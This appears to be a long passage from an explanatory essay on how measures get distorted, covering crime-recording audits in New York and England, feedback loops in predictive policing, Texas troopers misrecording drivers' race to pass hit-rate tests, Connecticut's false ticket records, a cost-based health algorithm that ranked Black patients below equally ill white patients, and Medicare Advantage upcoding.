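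Franklin Zimring, a criminologist at Berkeley, compared the NYPD's figures for homicide, robbery, car theft and burglary with insurance claims, health statistics and victim surveys. He found a near-exact correlation, according to the Marron Institute's *Is the NYPD Juking Its Stats?*. Precinct commanders have no influence over insurers' files, so the correlation is strong evidence that those four crimes really fell.

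The Society Pages, a sociology website, also compares homicide with grand larceny. Homicides fell by about 76 per cent between 1993 and 2009, from 1,951 to 471, while grand larceny fell by only about 55 per cent. Homicides are hard to downgrade, whereas an officer can turn a grand larceny into a lesser theft by recording a lower value for the stolen property. If downgrading had produced most of the fall in crime, one would expect grand larceny to have fallen more than homicide. The comparison is only suggestive, because different crimes need not fall at the same rate, and inflation pushes more thefts over a fixed dollar threshold.

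The best evidence on the other side concerns assault, which Zimring's comparison did not cover. Eterno and colleagues cite city health data in which emergency-room visits for assault rose from 25,181 in 1999 to 47,779 in 2006, while the NYPD reported a substantial decline in assaults. Visits for assaults with firearms rose from 224 to 514. But the city had more than 600 murders in 1999, so the health data probably missed many shootings, and some of the increase may come from better coverage by hospitals. Even so, the police figures for assault may well be much less reliable than those for car theft, because whether an assault is serious is often a matter of judgement.

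Only enormous manipulation could explain the whole decline. If officers hid no index crimes in 1990 and half of them by the end of the period, a recorded fall of 80 per cent would correspond to a real fall of 60 per cent. New York became much safer, even though its officers did alter reports.

### The 2014 audit in England and Wales

HMIC's auditors examined reports of crime made to all 43 forces, listened to the calls, and checked whether the police had recorded the crimes that the rules required. From a national sample of 6,880 reported crimes, they estimated that 19 per cent (plus or minus two percentage points) went unrecorded, or more than 800,000 crimes a year.

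| Offence | Estimated share unrecorded, 2014 |
|---|---|
| Violence against the person | 33% |
| Sexual offences | 26% |
| Other offences, excluding fraud | 17% |
| Robbery | 14% |
| Criminal damage and arson | 14% |
| Burglary | 11% |

It is unclear how much of this was due to targets. An assistant chief constable in one force thought burglary and robbery figures were too high and emailed all staff, telling them to investigate such reports before recording them. About a fifth of the officers and staff with recording duties who answered an online survey said they had felt pressure not to record a crime in the previous six months, though people with a grievance were probably more likely to answer. HMIC wrote to 20 people whose evidence to Parliament suggested they had direct knowledge of manipulation. Only two replied, and neither substantiated the allegations.

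HMIC blamed the under-recording of crime mainly on poor supervision and ignorance of the rules. The pattern across offences gives this some support, because burglary was often the subject of targets and yet the police recorded it best. Burglary victims have a reason to insist on a record, because they usually need a crime number for their insurers. The inspectors also found that 96 per cent of the records they checked were correctly classified, so the main problem in England was that police left crimes out, rather than that they downgraded them. But the audit took place four years after the national targets ended, and HMIC thought that habits from that period had survived. Supervisors who didn't ask why an officer had recorded nothing may have been careless, or they may have preferred lower crime figures.

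Whether police recorded a crime depended heavily on how the report reached them. Specialist staff at crime-recording centres, who could enter a crime straight from a telephone call, recorded 98 per cent of the crimes they should have. The figure was 81 per cent for calls that began as incident records, and 55 per cent for reports held on specialist departments' separate computer systems, many of them about vulnerable adults and children. The centres mostly received simpler and less serious cases, so the gap is larger than the benefit of taking the decision away from the officer.

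### The lost quality mark

British official statistics that meet a code of practice carry a quality mark, which was called National Statistics in 2014 and is now called accredited official statistics. In January 2014 the UK Statistics Authority removed the mark from police-recorded crime figures, citing accumulating evidence that the underlying data might be unreliable. HMIC published its audit ten months later.

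Recording has since become much more accurate. *How effectively do the police record crime?*, published in August 2025 by the inspectorate, now called HMICFRS, estimates that forces record 94.8 per cent of reported crime, including 93.6 per cent of violence and 95.9 per cent of sexual offences. They still miss about 285,000 crimes a year. In cases they closed as antisocial behaviour against a particular person, for example, they had recorded only 52 per cent of the crimes involved.

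The inspections have created a new target, the public grade that forces receive for recording crime. The Office for Statistics Regulation's *The quality of police recorded crime statistics for England and Wales* (2024) reports that some forces now record doubtful cases for fear of failing an inspection. HMICFRS puts over-recording at 2.3 per cent, or roughly 122,000 crimes a year. This error is smaller than the under-recording it replaced, and probably less harmful, since a victim whose crime goes unrecorded is less likely to get an investigation or support.

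Better recording also makes the country look more dangerous. Police recorded 3.9 million offences in 2015/16 and 5.24 million in 2025, according to Sky News' *Knife crime in England and Wales drops by 10%, data shows* (2026). The Office for National Statistics (ONS) attributes the decade's increases largely to improved recording. The inspectorate estimates that the share of reported crimes that police record rose from 80.5 to 94.8 per cent. If the number of reported crimes had stayed the same, that change would have raised the total from 3.9 million to about 4.6 million, roughly half of the increase. The rest must come from other things, such as changes in the counting rules, over-recording, more reporting by victims or more crime. The UK government warned in 2014 that better recording might raise the figures, and said that such a rise should be welcomed.

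By July 2026, the homicide figures were the only police figures to have regained the mark, which they did in 2016, according to ONS's *Crime in England and Wales QMI* (2026). ONS was still carrying out its plan to improve the police figures. For long-term trends it prefers the Crime Survey for England and Wales, which asks people in about 31,000 households about crimes they have experienced. Changes in police practice cannot affect the survey's results. However, its response rate has dropped from 70 per cent before the pandemic to 48 per cent.

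In a January 2026 white paper the UK government promised to restore national targets for police forces. The new system places each force in one of four performance levels, and Mason (2026), in *Forces ranked in terms of performance for first time in new framework*, reported the first ranking in July. JUSTICE, a law reform charity, warns of perverse incentives in its response, *Policing White Paper*. It notes that after Manchester's chief constable made arrests a priority, arrests rose by 52 per cent but charges by only 30 per cent. That is still a large rise in charges, and the gap could mean either that officers made arrests to satisfy a quota or that they pursued weaker cases they had previously neglected.

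### Training software on compromised records

Predictive policing software uses past records to forecast where crime will occur or who will be involved in it. In *Dirty Data, Bad Predictions* (2019), Rashida Richardson, Jason Schultz and Kate Crawford examined 13 American jurisdictions that had used or developed such tools while under official investigation or court supervision for corrupt, racially biased or otherwise illegal policing.

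Their term "dirty data" covers figures that officers falsified, but also accurate records of unlawful stops and arrests. An English-style audit would find nothing wrong with the accurate records, because the stops and arrests did happen. They concluded that data from a period of unlawful policing in Chicago went directly into the city's predictive system. They found a very high risk of the same thing in New Orleans, while the authorities in Maricopa County, Arizona, had published too little for anyone to tell. The study traces where the data came from but does not measure how wrong the predictions were as a result.

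Errors in crime records spoil forecasts of where crime will happen when the errors differ between districts. If officers everywhere ignored a third of violent crimes, the most violent district would still rank first. But a commander who hides burglaries makes the precinct look safe and may lose patrols that its residents need. Heavy patrolling makes a district look more dangerous, because officers find more offences where they spend more time.

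### The feedback loop

Suppose two districts, A and B, have the same amount of drug dealing, and the police learn of it only when a patrol comes across it. Past patrols concentrated on A, so the records show 60 offences there and 40 in B. The software ranks A higher, so the department sends eight of its ten patrols to A every week. Each patrol finds five offences in either district.

| | Recorded in A | Recorded in B | A's share |
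|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| After 1 week | 100 | 50 | 67% |
| After 5 weeks | 260 | 90 | 74% |
| After 20 weeks | 860 | 240 | 78% |

A's share of recorded offences is approaching 80 per cent, which is its share of the patrols. The new records are all accurate, and every week they seem to confirm the forecast, even though the districts are identical. A more cautious department might send patrols in proportion to the records, six to A and four to B. Each week would then add 30 recorded offences in A and 20 in B, so A's share would stay at 60 per cent. The error would not grow, but new data would not correct it.

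Reports from the public weaken the loop. Suppose residents of each district also report 30 crimes a week. With eight patrols in A and two in B, the department then adds 70 records in A and 40 in B, and A's share of the records settles near 64 per cent instead of 80. In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2018), Danielle Ensign and colleagues proved more generally that residents' reports reduce the runaway effect but cannot remove it by themselves. They propose giving less weight to offences that police discover in heavily patrolled places. In the example, dividing the week's discoveries by the number of patrols gives five in both districts.

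Kristian Lum and William Isaac simulated what the loop might do in a real city in *To Predict and Serve?* (2016). They ran a published version of the algorithm behind PredPol, then a leading American product, on drug crimes recorded in Oakland, California. It would have sent police to Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although survey data suggested that the two groups used drugs at similar rates. PredPol said that it did not use drug offences.

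A system that uses only crimes reported by victims, such as burglary, largely avoids the loop. But its data depend on who calls the police, and ONS estimates that the public reports only about 42 per cent of the crimes that can be compared with police figures. Districts where people distrust the police may look safer than they are.

The main field evidence, a randomised trial in Los Angeles, is more reassuring. Jeffrey Brantingham, a co-founder of PredPol, and two colleagues reported in 2018 that the racial make-up of arrests did not differ significantly between days when officers followed the algorithm and days when they followed a human analyst's map. But the analysts also worked from police records, so both methods could have been biased, and the trial shows only that the software was no worse than existing practice.

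### Predictive policing in 2025 and 2026

The best-known American prediction systems are no longer in use. In 2019, Chicago stopped using its list of people at risk of involvement in shootings. Los Angeles dropped PredPol in 2020, and the company behind it, by then called Geolitica, closed at the end of 2023. Other products still include forecasting, often as one feature of a larger package for managing patrols.

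Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned systems that predict whether a person will commit a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits. It does not ban forecasts of where crime will occur, the kind of prediction in which the feedback loop operates. The risk scores used by courts raise a related problem about what police records measure, because they are often trained on rearrests.

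Britain is moving towards more use of crime prediction. Amnesty International UK reported in *Automated Racism* (2025) that almost three-quarters of the country's police forces had used predictive tools, mostly to forecast where crime would happen. In August 2025 the government announced plans for an AI-assisted map of where crime is likely to happen, which it wants working by 2030. In the January 2026 white paper that restored national targets, the government also asks every force to adopt the latest technology. If the new targets lead some forces to leave crimes out of their records again, a map trained on those records will show the areas they police as safer than they are.

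## Drivers' race in police records: a fairness measure altered by those it measures

American police officers commonly record the race of the drivers they stop, and researchers and state governments use these records to test for racial bias. Officers therefore produce the data used to judge their own fairness, just as they produce the data on crime. If an officer records a robbery as a lesser crime, the victim can contradict the record, but a driver who is searched and released has little reason to check which race the officer wrote down, and usually nobody else checks it either.

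### What a hit rate can show

The reasoning behind the hit-rate test comes from the economist Gary Becker. An officer who cares only about finding contraband will apply the same threshold to everyone, searching drivers whose chance of carrying it is high enough. An officer biased against Hispanic drivers will set a lower threshold for them, so more of those searches will find nothing.

Becker's argument concerns drivers who only just meet the threshold for a search, but police records give the average hit rate for everyone searched. Suppose an officer searches every driver with at least a 10 per cent chance of carrying contraband. Of the white drivers searched, half have a 10 per cent chance and half a 50 per cent chance, so the hit rate is 30 per cent. Of the Hispanic drivers searched, half have a 10 per cent chance and half a 30 per cent chance, so the hit rate is 20 per cent. The test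 would suggest bias against Hispanic drivers, even though the officer used the same threshold for both groups. Equal hit rates can also hide a lower threshold for one group. Economists call this the inframarginality problem.

In Texas the problem seems to be small. Feigenberg and Miller (2021), in *Would Eliminating Racial Disparities in Motor Vehicle Searches Have Efficiency Costs?*, studied speeding stops by the state's highway patrol. It is close to chance which trooper stops a speeding driver at a given place and time, and troopers differ a lot in how often they search: some search almost nobody, others 3 per cent of the drivers they stop. Troopers who search twice as often find contraband about twice as often, so their hit rates are similar. If troopers searched the most suspicious drivers first, those who search more would have lower hit rates, because they would also be searching less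 suspicious drivers. Troopers apparently cannot tell which of the drivers they might search are more likely to carry contraband, so the average hit rate is a reasonable guide to the rate for drivers who only just seem suspicious enough to search.

Compared with white drivers stopped at similar places and times, Hispanic drivers were about 70 per cent more likely to be searched, and the searches were about 30 per cent less likely to find anything. Under Becker's test, the lower success rate points to bias, but the test does not measure how often officers search each group. Feigenberg and Miller found that troopers were about 160 per cent more likely to search Black drivers than white drivers, yet extra searches of the two groups were about equally productive, which would count as equal treatment under Becker's test. They calculate that troopers could search every group at the same rate, with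 the same total number of searches, and find more contraband.

### The incentive to change the entry

A 2001 Texas law requires the Department of Public Safety, which runs the highway patrol, to publish an annual report on traffic stops as background on racial profiling. The report breaks down stops, searches and citations by race. Since 2011, a state commission has also published hit rates by race for each police department. Until November 2015, troopers did not have to ask drivers their race and recorded it using their own "best judgement".

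*Not so black and white*, by the economist Elizabeth Luh (2022), models what a biased trooper might do under these rules. In the model, troopers search a driver when the chance of finding contraband exceeds a threshold, and biased troopers set a lower threshold for minority drivers. A biased trooper accumulates failed searches of Hispanic drivers and risks punishment if somebody notices. Recording some of those drivers as White reduces the risk.

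A biased trooper has less reason to record a Hispanic driver as White after a successful search. If the trooper finds drugs, the case may go to court, where a judge or lawyer could notice the wrong race on the report. Recording the race correctly also helps the trooper, because a successful search raises the hit rate for Hispanic drivers. The model therefore predicts that biased troopers will record Hispanic drivers as White more often after failed searches than after successful ones. Honest mistakes, such as those made in poor light, should be equally common after both.

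The invented figures below show what happens if a trooper moves 15 failed searches from one group to the other.

| | Searches | Finds | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hispanic drivers, true record | 100 | 34 | 34% |
| White drivers, true record | 300 | 120 | 40% |
| Hispanic drivers, altered record | 85 | 34 | 40% |
| White drivers, altered record | 315 | 120 | 38% |

The trooper searched the same people and found the same contraband, but the six-point gap has disappeared and the hit rate is now slightly lower for white drivers.

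The model assumes that the risk of punishment depends on how biased the trooper really is. But a supervisor using the published measure sees only the hit rate, and a fair trooper can have a low hit rate for Hispanic drivers, as the earlier example showed. That trooper would have the same reason as a biased one to misrecord a driver's race, so misrecording could reflect a fear of looking biased rather than actual bias. Feigenberg and Miller's results make this less of a worry in Texas than it would be elsewhere.

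It is also unclear how much pressure the troopers were under. Luh infers from the published reports that the troopers knew about hit rates, and found that their estimated bias in 2010 to 2013 was unrelated to their pay, promotion or departure in the next two years. Misrecording may have protected the biased troopers, as Luh suggests, but the result would be the same if the department never looked at individual hit rates.

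### Working out who the drivers were

Nobody had a reliable record of the drivers' race, so Luh estimated it from their names and home addresses. The data covered about 12 million stops, including nearly 220,000 searches, between 2010 and November 2015. Luh started from the recorded race and changed it to Hispanic if more than 90 per cent of people with the driver's surname were Hispanic in census data and the driver lived either in a ZIP code where more than 75 per cent of residents were Hispanic or in a Spanish-speaking country.

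This method misclassifies some drivers, and it misses Hispanic drivers who live in mixed neighbourhoods. These errors don't matter for Luh's purpose as long as they are no more common after failed searches than after successful ones.

Police recorded a different race in roughly 26 per cent of successful searches of drivers estimated to be Hispanic. The rate was 2.3 percentage points higher after failed searches, allowing for the county, the time of the stop and the vehicle. For Black and Asian drivers, the rate did not differ significantly between failed and successful searches.

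Most of the mismatches, then, were unrelated to the outcome of the search. Some were arguably not errors, because Hispanic is officially an ethnicity rather than a race, so a Hispanic driver can also be white. These mismatches still affected the hit-rate test.

| Hit rate, all troopers | Race as recorded | Race as estimated |
|---|---|---|
| White drivers | 38.1% | 40.2% |
| Hispanic drivers | 27.7% | 24.7% |
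| Gap | 10.4 points | 15.5 points |

The gap was about a third smaller in the records, but applying the test to the whole force would still have revealed it. The 2.3-point difference explains little of the change, since by itself it would raise the Hispanic hit rate by only about 0.6 points. The rest presumably reflects differences between places and kinds of stop. For example, troopers in some counties may have recorded many Hispanic drivers as White and also seldom found contraband. The white hit rate can fall without any dishonesty, because adding searches from a group with a low hit rate lowers it even if the trooper adds them at random.

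The effect was larger among troopers with higher estimated bias. Luh summarises it as a 17 per cent rise in the recorded Hispanic hit rate for one standard deviation of estimated bias, which would take the rate from 34 per cent to about 40 per cent, as in the invented example. However, the underlying calculation compares quarters of the force. In the second quarter, where estimated bias was close to zero, the recorded hit rate was 6.1 percentage points lower for Hispanic drivers than for white drivers. In the most biased quarter the gap was half a point, so a supervisor using the test would have cleared the troopers whom Luh considers the worst.

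### Whether troopers did it on purpose

A trooper's estimated bias is the difference between the trooper's misrecording rates for failed and successful searches of Hispanic drivers. Most troopers made few such searches, so the estimates are very noisy. The average standard error was about 50 percentage points, while the standard deviation across troopers was 28. Correcting for noise reduced the standard deviation to 6 points. Luh's 2020 draft of *Not So Black and White* estimated that over 30 per cent of troopers were misrecording. The abstract of the 2022 version omits this count, which seems sensible given how noisy the estimates are.

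The noise also affects the 17 per cent result. Ranking troopers by how much more often they recorded Hispanic drivers as non-Hispanic after failed searches than after successful ones will put those with raised Hispanic hit rates at the top, even if every wrong entry was an honest mistake. The result is good evidence of how far such entries can distort the test, but much weaker evidence that the troopers in the top quarter meant to distort it.

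The difference of 2.3 points across the whole force is the better evidence of intent because it does not depend on ranking anyone. But it may have an innocent explanation. A trooper who finds drugs will usually spend longer with the driver and fill in more paperwork, and so may record the driver's race correctly more often. Honest errors would then be more common after failed searches, which is the same pattern the model predicts for dishonest ones.

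Officers disagree about who is Hispanic. In *Testing for racial bias using inconsistent perceptions of race*, Gera and Pierson (2024) tracked drivers stopped more than once in Arizona, Colorado and Texas. They found that 9 per cent of these drivers (5 per cent in Texas) had different races on different records. Of the drivers with inconsistent records, three-quarters were recorded as Hispanic at one stop and White at another. We can therefore infer very little about a trooper from a single mismatch.

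Complaints against troopers provide a check from outside the stop records. Troopers whose estimated bias was one standard deviation higher were 1.5 percentage points more likely to have a complaint on file, compared with an average of 6 per cent. This supports Luh's interpretation, since the drivers who complained did not fill in the race box. However, only 334 of 1,873 complaints identified the trooper, mostly because Texas withholds the names of troopers who were not disciplined.

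On balance, some troopers probably did hide failed searches of Hispanic drivers, but the evidence cannot establish how many or identify them reliably.

Gera and Pierson also tested for bias in a way that is harder to defeat by changing the recorded race: they compared how police treated the same driver at different stops. Drivers recorded as white at some stops and Hispanic at others were 0.4 percentage points more likely to be searched when recorded as Hispanic, against an average search rate of 1.7 per cent. If officers sometimes search a Hispanic driver and then write "White", the comparison will understate the bias. However, the test covers only drivers whose race officers perceive inconsistently, and the decision to search may influence how an officer perceives the driver.

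### The 2015 exposure

In November 2015 the Austin television station KXAN reported that troopers were recording large numbers of minority drivers, mostly Hispanic, as White. A week later, at a hearing in the state legislature, the Department of Public Safety blamed a computer fault. By 23 November it had a new rule requiring troopers to ask drivers their race.

The records then changed as they would if troopers had stopped misrecording race. Compared with the second quarter of troopers, the recorded Hispanic hit rate fell by 10 points in the most biased quarter and rose by 5 points in the quarter at the other end, whose successful searches of Hispanic drivers had been more likely to be recorded as searches of White drivers. When Luh used estimated race for the years before the rule, neither change was significant, so the troopers had probably changed what they wrote rather than whom they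 searched. Some of the change in recorded rates would have happened anyway through regression to the mean, which is also why the top 1 per cent of hospitals in the ministry's example score lower the next year.

Hit rates also rose, from 34 to 46 per cent for Hispanic drivers and from about 40 to 50 per cent for white drivers, which narrowed the gap from about 6 points to 4. Luh attributes the rise partly to troopers searching more carefully once they could no longer hide their failures. That is possible, but it does not easily explain the rise for white drivers, and there was no similar force without the new rule for comparison.

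Luh also looked for consequences for the troopers. By 2019, monthly pay had grown by $89 less for the most biased quarter of troopers than for the second quarter. But it had grown by $102 less for the quarter with the opposite recording pattern, and the result for the most biased troopers was no longer significant after the correction for noise. These results do not prove that the department had started to punish bias.

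Asking drivers their race is a simple remedy, and troopers can no longer excuse a wrong entry as a mistaken guess. But the entry was supposed to record how the driver looked to the trooper, and it now records how the driver identifies. A trooper's prejudice depends on how the driver looks, so hit rates from before and after the rule are not quite comparable, even if every entry is honest.

### Connecticut's unmatched tickets

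Connecticut passed a law on racial-profiling data in 1999. In 2023 the Connecticut Racial Profiling Prohibition Project, which analyses the data, published an audit comparing state police records with tickets held by the courts. Of 804,063 infraction records from 2014 to 2021, 25,966 had no matching ticket. The Office of Governor Lamont's *Governor Lamont Commissions Independent Review of Falsified Reporting of Traffic Records* (2023) says that troopers had also failed to report at least 16,000 records, and that errors had declined each year.

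At first, the Connecticut case resembled the one in Texas. The unmatched records were disproportionately of white drivers, and the ACLU of Connecticut's *New Report on False State Police Ticket Records Raises Questions and Concerns* (2024) describes the missing records as those of Black and brown drivers. Both kinds of error would make the state police appear to stop a larger share of white drivers than they did.

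But removing the unmatched records lowers the white share only from 68.3 to 67.98 per cent. Those figures imply that nearly 80 per cent of the unmatched records were of white drivers, so white drivers were overrepresented among them, but the records were too few to change the statewide share much. Even if all 25,966 had been of white drivers, removing them would have lowered the share only to about 67.2 per cent. The effect could be greater locally, because most of the errors came from four of the 12 state police troops.

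The governor commissioned an independent investigation, led by the former federal prosecutor Deirdre Daly, which reported in early 2024 that most of the errors came from poor data entry and training. Connecticut Public's *Investigation finds ‘significant failures’ by CT State Police regarding racial profiling data* reports that 74 of the 81 serving troopers and constables identified by the audit had probably not engaged in deliberate misconduct. The cases of the other seven went to internal affairs. The investigators found no evidence that anyone had acted "with the intention of skewing racial profiling data", according to News 12 Connecticut's *‘Witch hunt.’ Investigation clears most state troopers of writing false tickets*.

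In 2018 commanders learned that four troopers had falsified records to look more productive to their supervisors. An internal audit then found signs of a wider problem, but the commanders did not respond effectively. Although the troopers were gaming a measure of how hard they worked, the record of each invented stop had to include the driver's race, so the false records also contaminated the fairness data.

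The ACLU of Connecticut objects that random carelessness should not produce a racial pattern, or cluster in four troops when the other eight use the same software. The clustering suggests that supervision or local habits mattered. The racial pattern is weaker evidence, since carelessness alone could produce it if the four troops patrol areas with more white drivers, or if careless troopers enter White by default. The organisation's criticism of the investigation's scope is stronger, because the investigators did not examine the missing records or look closely at retired troopers, one of whom had submitted 1,350 tickets that the auditors thought very likely to be false. The audit had also found about 32,000 records with only a doubtful match and 52,000 that appeared to be duplicates.

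However, the errors in Connecticut fit an attempt to pass a test for bias much less well than those in Texas. To raise the hit rate for Hispanic drivers, a trooper has to record failed searches of them under another race, and in Texas failed searches were somewhat more likely to be misrecorded this way. An invented ticket without a search leaves the hit rate unchanged. If the driver is recorded as white, it also lowers the recorded search rate for white drivers, which makes the police look more biased on that measure.

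The ACLU of Connecticut argues that intent does not matter, because inaccurate data do the same harm whatever the cause. That is true for a researcher measuring bias, who needs to know how many entries are wrong and whether the errors vary with race or with the outcome of the search. Intent matters more to a police force deciding what to do, because better software and training should prevent most careless errors but will not stop a trooper who deliberately makes a false entry.

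Connecticut could also compare its records with court tickets, whereas Luh had to estimate race from surnames and ZIP codes. Court tickets can reveal an invented stop but not a failed search entered under the wrong race, because a driver who gets only a warning never appears in the court's files. In June 2026, the Connecticut project, known as CTRP3, published an analysis of stops from 2023 and 2024.

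## Health need measured by spending and by diagnosis codes

A measure can be unfair to a group even when every record behind it is accurate and nobody has tried to influence it. This happened with software that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. The software predicted how much each patient would cost, and Black patients tended to cost less than equally ill white patients.

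### Predicting cost to find the sickest patients

Many American health systems run care-management programmes for people with complex illnesses. Dedicated nurses coordinate these patients' treatment, and clinics set aside extra appointments for them. Places are expensive, so hospitals and insurers use commercial software to find the patients who would benefit most. By industry estimates, such software scores about 200 million people a year.

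Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, studied one widely used product at a large academic hospital, using its scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients between 2013 and 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for its programme, and asked the doctors of those above the 55th to consider enrolling them. The product was trained to predict a patient's total medical spending in the next year from one year's insurance claims, which included diagnoses, medications and costs. It did not use race.

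The scores were well calibrated across races as predictions of cost, so a hospital that tested the software against cost would have found almost nothing wrong. Black patients with the median score went on to cost $5,147 on average, and white patients $4,995. In the top 5 per cent of scores, the averages were $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients.

Obermeyer and colleagues also compared the scores with illness. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. A count of recorded conditions is an imperfect measure of health, because people who seldom see a doctor receive fewer diagnoses. But clinical measurements also showed that Black patients had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same score.

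Among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, care for Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than care for white patients. Black patients had lower costs for specialists and inpatient surgery, but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis. Everyone in the study had insurance, so lack of coverage does not explain the gap. The likely reasons include difficulty getting transport or time off work, distrust of doctors, and doctors' prejudice, though the study could not separate them. An accurate prediction of cost had to rank Black patients below equally ill white patients, so making the prediction more accurate would not have corrected the ranking.

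The training procedure selected whatever best predicted spending, without anyone gaming the measure. Spending depends partly on how easily people get care. In the formula from the hospital-ranking example, M = G + e, the error e was lower on average for Black patients. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (Loftus, Russell and colleagues, 2018) makes the general point that neither calibration nor equalised odds prevents a model from preserving a bias already in the outcome.

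### Changing the label

Obermeyer and colleagues simulated removing the bias to estimate how much it mattered. They replaced healthier white patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of the automatically identified group rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. The paper's abstract describes these figures as the percentage of Black patients receiving extra help, which is easy to misread as the share of all Black patients who receive it.

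No hospital could have achieved all of that change, because the simulation used patients' actual illnesses, which a hospital would have had to predict. The researchers therefore also trained three new models on the hospital's data. None used race as an input, and they differed only in the label they were trained to predict. The table describes the 3 per cent of patients whom each model scored highest.

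| Label | Black share of the group | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% |

Switching the label from total cost to chronic conditions nearly doubled the Black share of the group. The group then accounted for less of the hospital's total spending, but its share of avoidable costs hardly changed. These programmes save money mainly by preventing emergencies, so the case for total cost as a label looks weak even on financial grounds.

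Doctors' judgement did little to correct the scores. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2 per cent were Black. If the hospital had enrolled patients at random from those with similar scores, the share would have been 18.3 per cent. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health at each score level would have raised the share to 26.9 per cent.

All of this assumes that the sickest patients gain most from the programme. Hospitals make the same assumption, but the study did not test it. Some patients may be too ill for a nurse's telephone call to prevent an emergency.

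The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients and found the same bias. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. When the researchers and the company tried a label that combined predicted health with predicted cost, the excess fell by 84 per cent, to 7,758. They planned to include the improvement in a later version.

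A federal regulation adopted in 2024 gave health providers that receive federal money until May 2025 to begin making reasonable efforts to identify decision-support tools that use race, sex, age or similar characteristics as inputs, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from them. Checking the inputs for race would not have exposed the problem with the cost algorithm, which did not use race. Finding that problem required questioning the label it was trained to predict.

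### How Medicare pays private insurers

A count of diagnosed conditions may measure health need better than spending does if nobody profits from adding to the count, but insurers in Medicare Advantage do profit from adding to it.

Medicare is the American government's health insurance for people aged 65 and over and some younger disabled people. In the traditional programme, the government pays doctors and hospitals for each service. In Medicare Advantage, it pays a private insurer a fixed amount per person, and the insurer pays for the care. By 2025, 55 per cent of eligible people had chosen a private plan. MedPAC, the commission that advises Congress on Medicare, projects in *The Medicare Advantage program* (2026) that the government will pay these plans $615 billion in 2026.

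If every person brought the same payment, insurers would want only healthy customers. Medicare therefore adjusts the payment for illness:

1. The insurer bids the amount it needs to cover a person of average health. Medicare compares the bid with a benchmark, normally between 95 and 115 per cent of what the traditional programme spends per person in that county.
2. Nearly all insurers bid below the benchmark. Medicare pays them the bid plus a rebate, usually 65 or 70 per cent of the difference, most of which goes on extra benefits for customers, such as dental care.
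3. Each customer gets a risk score, which is 1 for a person with average expected costs. It depends on age, sex and similar facts, and on the diagnoses that the insurer submitted for the previous year. A higher score brings a higher payment.
4. Medicare cuts all private plans' risk scores by 5.9 per cent, the legal minimum, because it knows that insurers record more diagnoses.

MedPAC gives the example of an 80-year-old man in 2022. The insurer received $6,726 a year for his age and sex, and $1,284 more for uncomplicated diabetes. If it also reported vascular disease, it received another $3,620, for a total of $11,630. The 20 most common conditions in private plans add an average of about $3,400 a year each.

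CMS calculates these values from patients in traditional Medicare. Doctors there are paid mostly for procedures, so they have little reason to record every condition. An insurer can therefore be overpaid even if all its diagnoses are true.

Suppose 10 in every 100 people have a disease that adds $3,000 a year to their costs, but doctors in traditional Medicare record it for only five. The costs of the other five raise the average for the 95 people without the code by about $158. CMS includes that amount in everyone's basic payment and values the code at the remaining $2,842. For 100 patients coded in the traditional way, these payments total about $30,000, which matches the cost of the disease. An insurer that records the disease in all 10 people gets 100 × $158 plus 10 × $2,842, or about $44,200, which is $14,200 more than the disease costs.

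### How much more the insurers record

*Upcoding* (Geruso and Layton, 2020) estimated that people in private Medicare plans have risk scores 6 to 16 per cent higher than they would have in traditional Medicare. MedPAC puts the difference at 17 per cent in 2023 and 14 per cent in 2024, and projects 10 per cent for 2026. The compulsory cut to scores would reduce the 2026 difference to about 4 per cent, which would still cost $22 billion.

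MedPAC assumes that people of the same age, sex, eligibility for Medicaid (insurance for people on low incomes) and institutional status are equally ill, on average, in both programmes. It attributes any remaining difference in scores to coding. If private plans attracted sicker people within those groups, the estimate would be too high. However, MedPAC cites a 2025 study by Jacobs and Layton, which found that people's scores rose rapidly after they switched from traditional Medicare to a private plan. The study estimated a coding difference of 18.6 per cent for 2021.

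Insurers find many of the extra diagnoses in two ways. In a health risk assessment, a nurse or doctor asks about a customer's health, sometimes on a home visit that the insurer arranges. In a chart review, staff or software search medical records for conditions that did not appear on the doctor's bill. MedPAC attributes about $34 billion of payments in 2023, and about half of the coding difference, to these methods. In the 2022 records, health risk assessments listed 5.7 million conditions for which no doctor or hospital had provided a service that year.

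The money also changes which insurers succeed. MedPAC imagines three plans that cover the same people at the same cost of $900 a month. Plan A has an average quality rating and a risk score of 0.97, which leaves it $15 a month per customer for extra benefits. Plan Z has the same risk score but the top quality rating, and gets $49. Plan B has the same quality rating as Plan A but has raised its risk score to 1.03 through coding, and gets $52. Plan B can therefore offer more extra benefits than Plan Z, despite its lower quality rating, and is likely to attract more customers.

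Private plans cost Medicare more than the traditional programme mainly because of favourable selection, rather than coding. The people who join private plans tend to cost less than their risk scores predict, and this would happen even if insurers never added a diagnosis. MedPAC estimates that favourable selection accounts for $57 billion of the $76 billion total excess in 2026. It resembles the lucky hospitals in the ministry's ranking, because the error in the score is not spread evenly between the people who join and those who do not.

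### Whether the extra illness is real

One defence of the insurers is that fuller coding reflects real illness, since a diabetic whose doctor forgot to record the disease is still diabetic. MedPAC accepts that private plans document illness more thoroughly, and lists this among the causes of the difference, along with fraudulent diagnoses. It says the available data often cannot separate these causes.

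This defence answers a charge of fraud but does not justify the payment. As the ten-patient example showed, Medicare overpays for true diagnoses if it sets their value using records that omit many of them. CMS could fix that by making doctors in traditional Medicare record every diagnosis, but this would create a lot of paperwork with no medical purpose.

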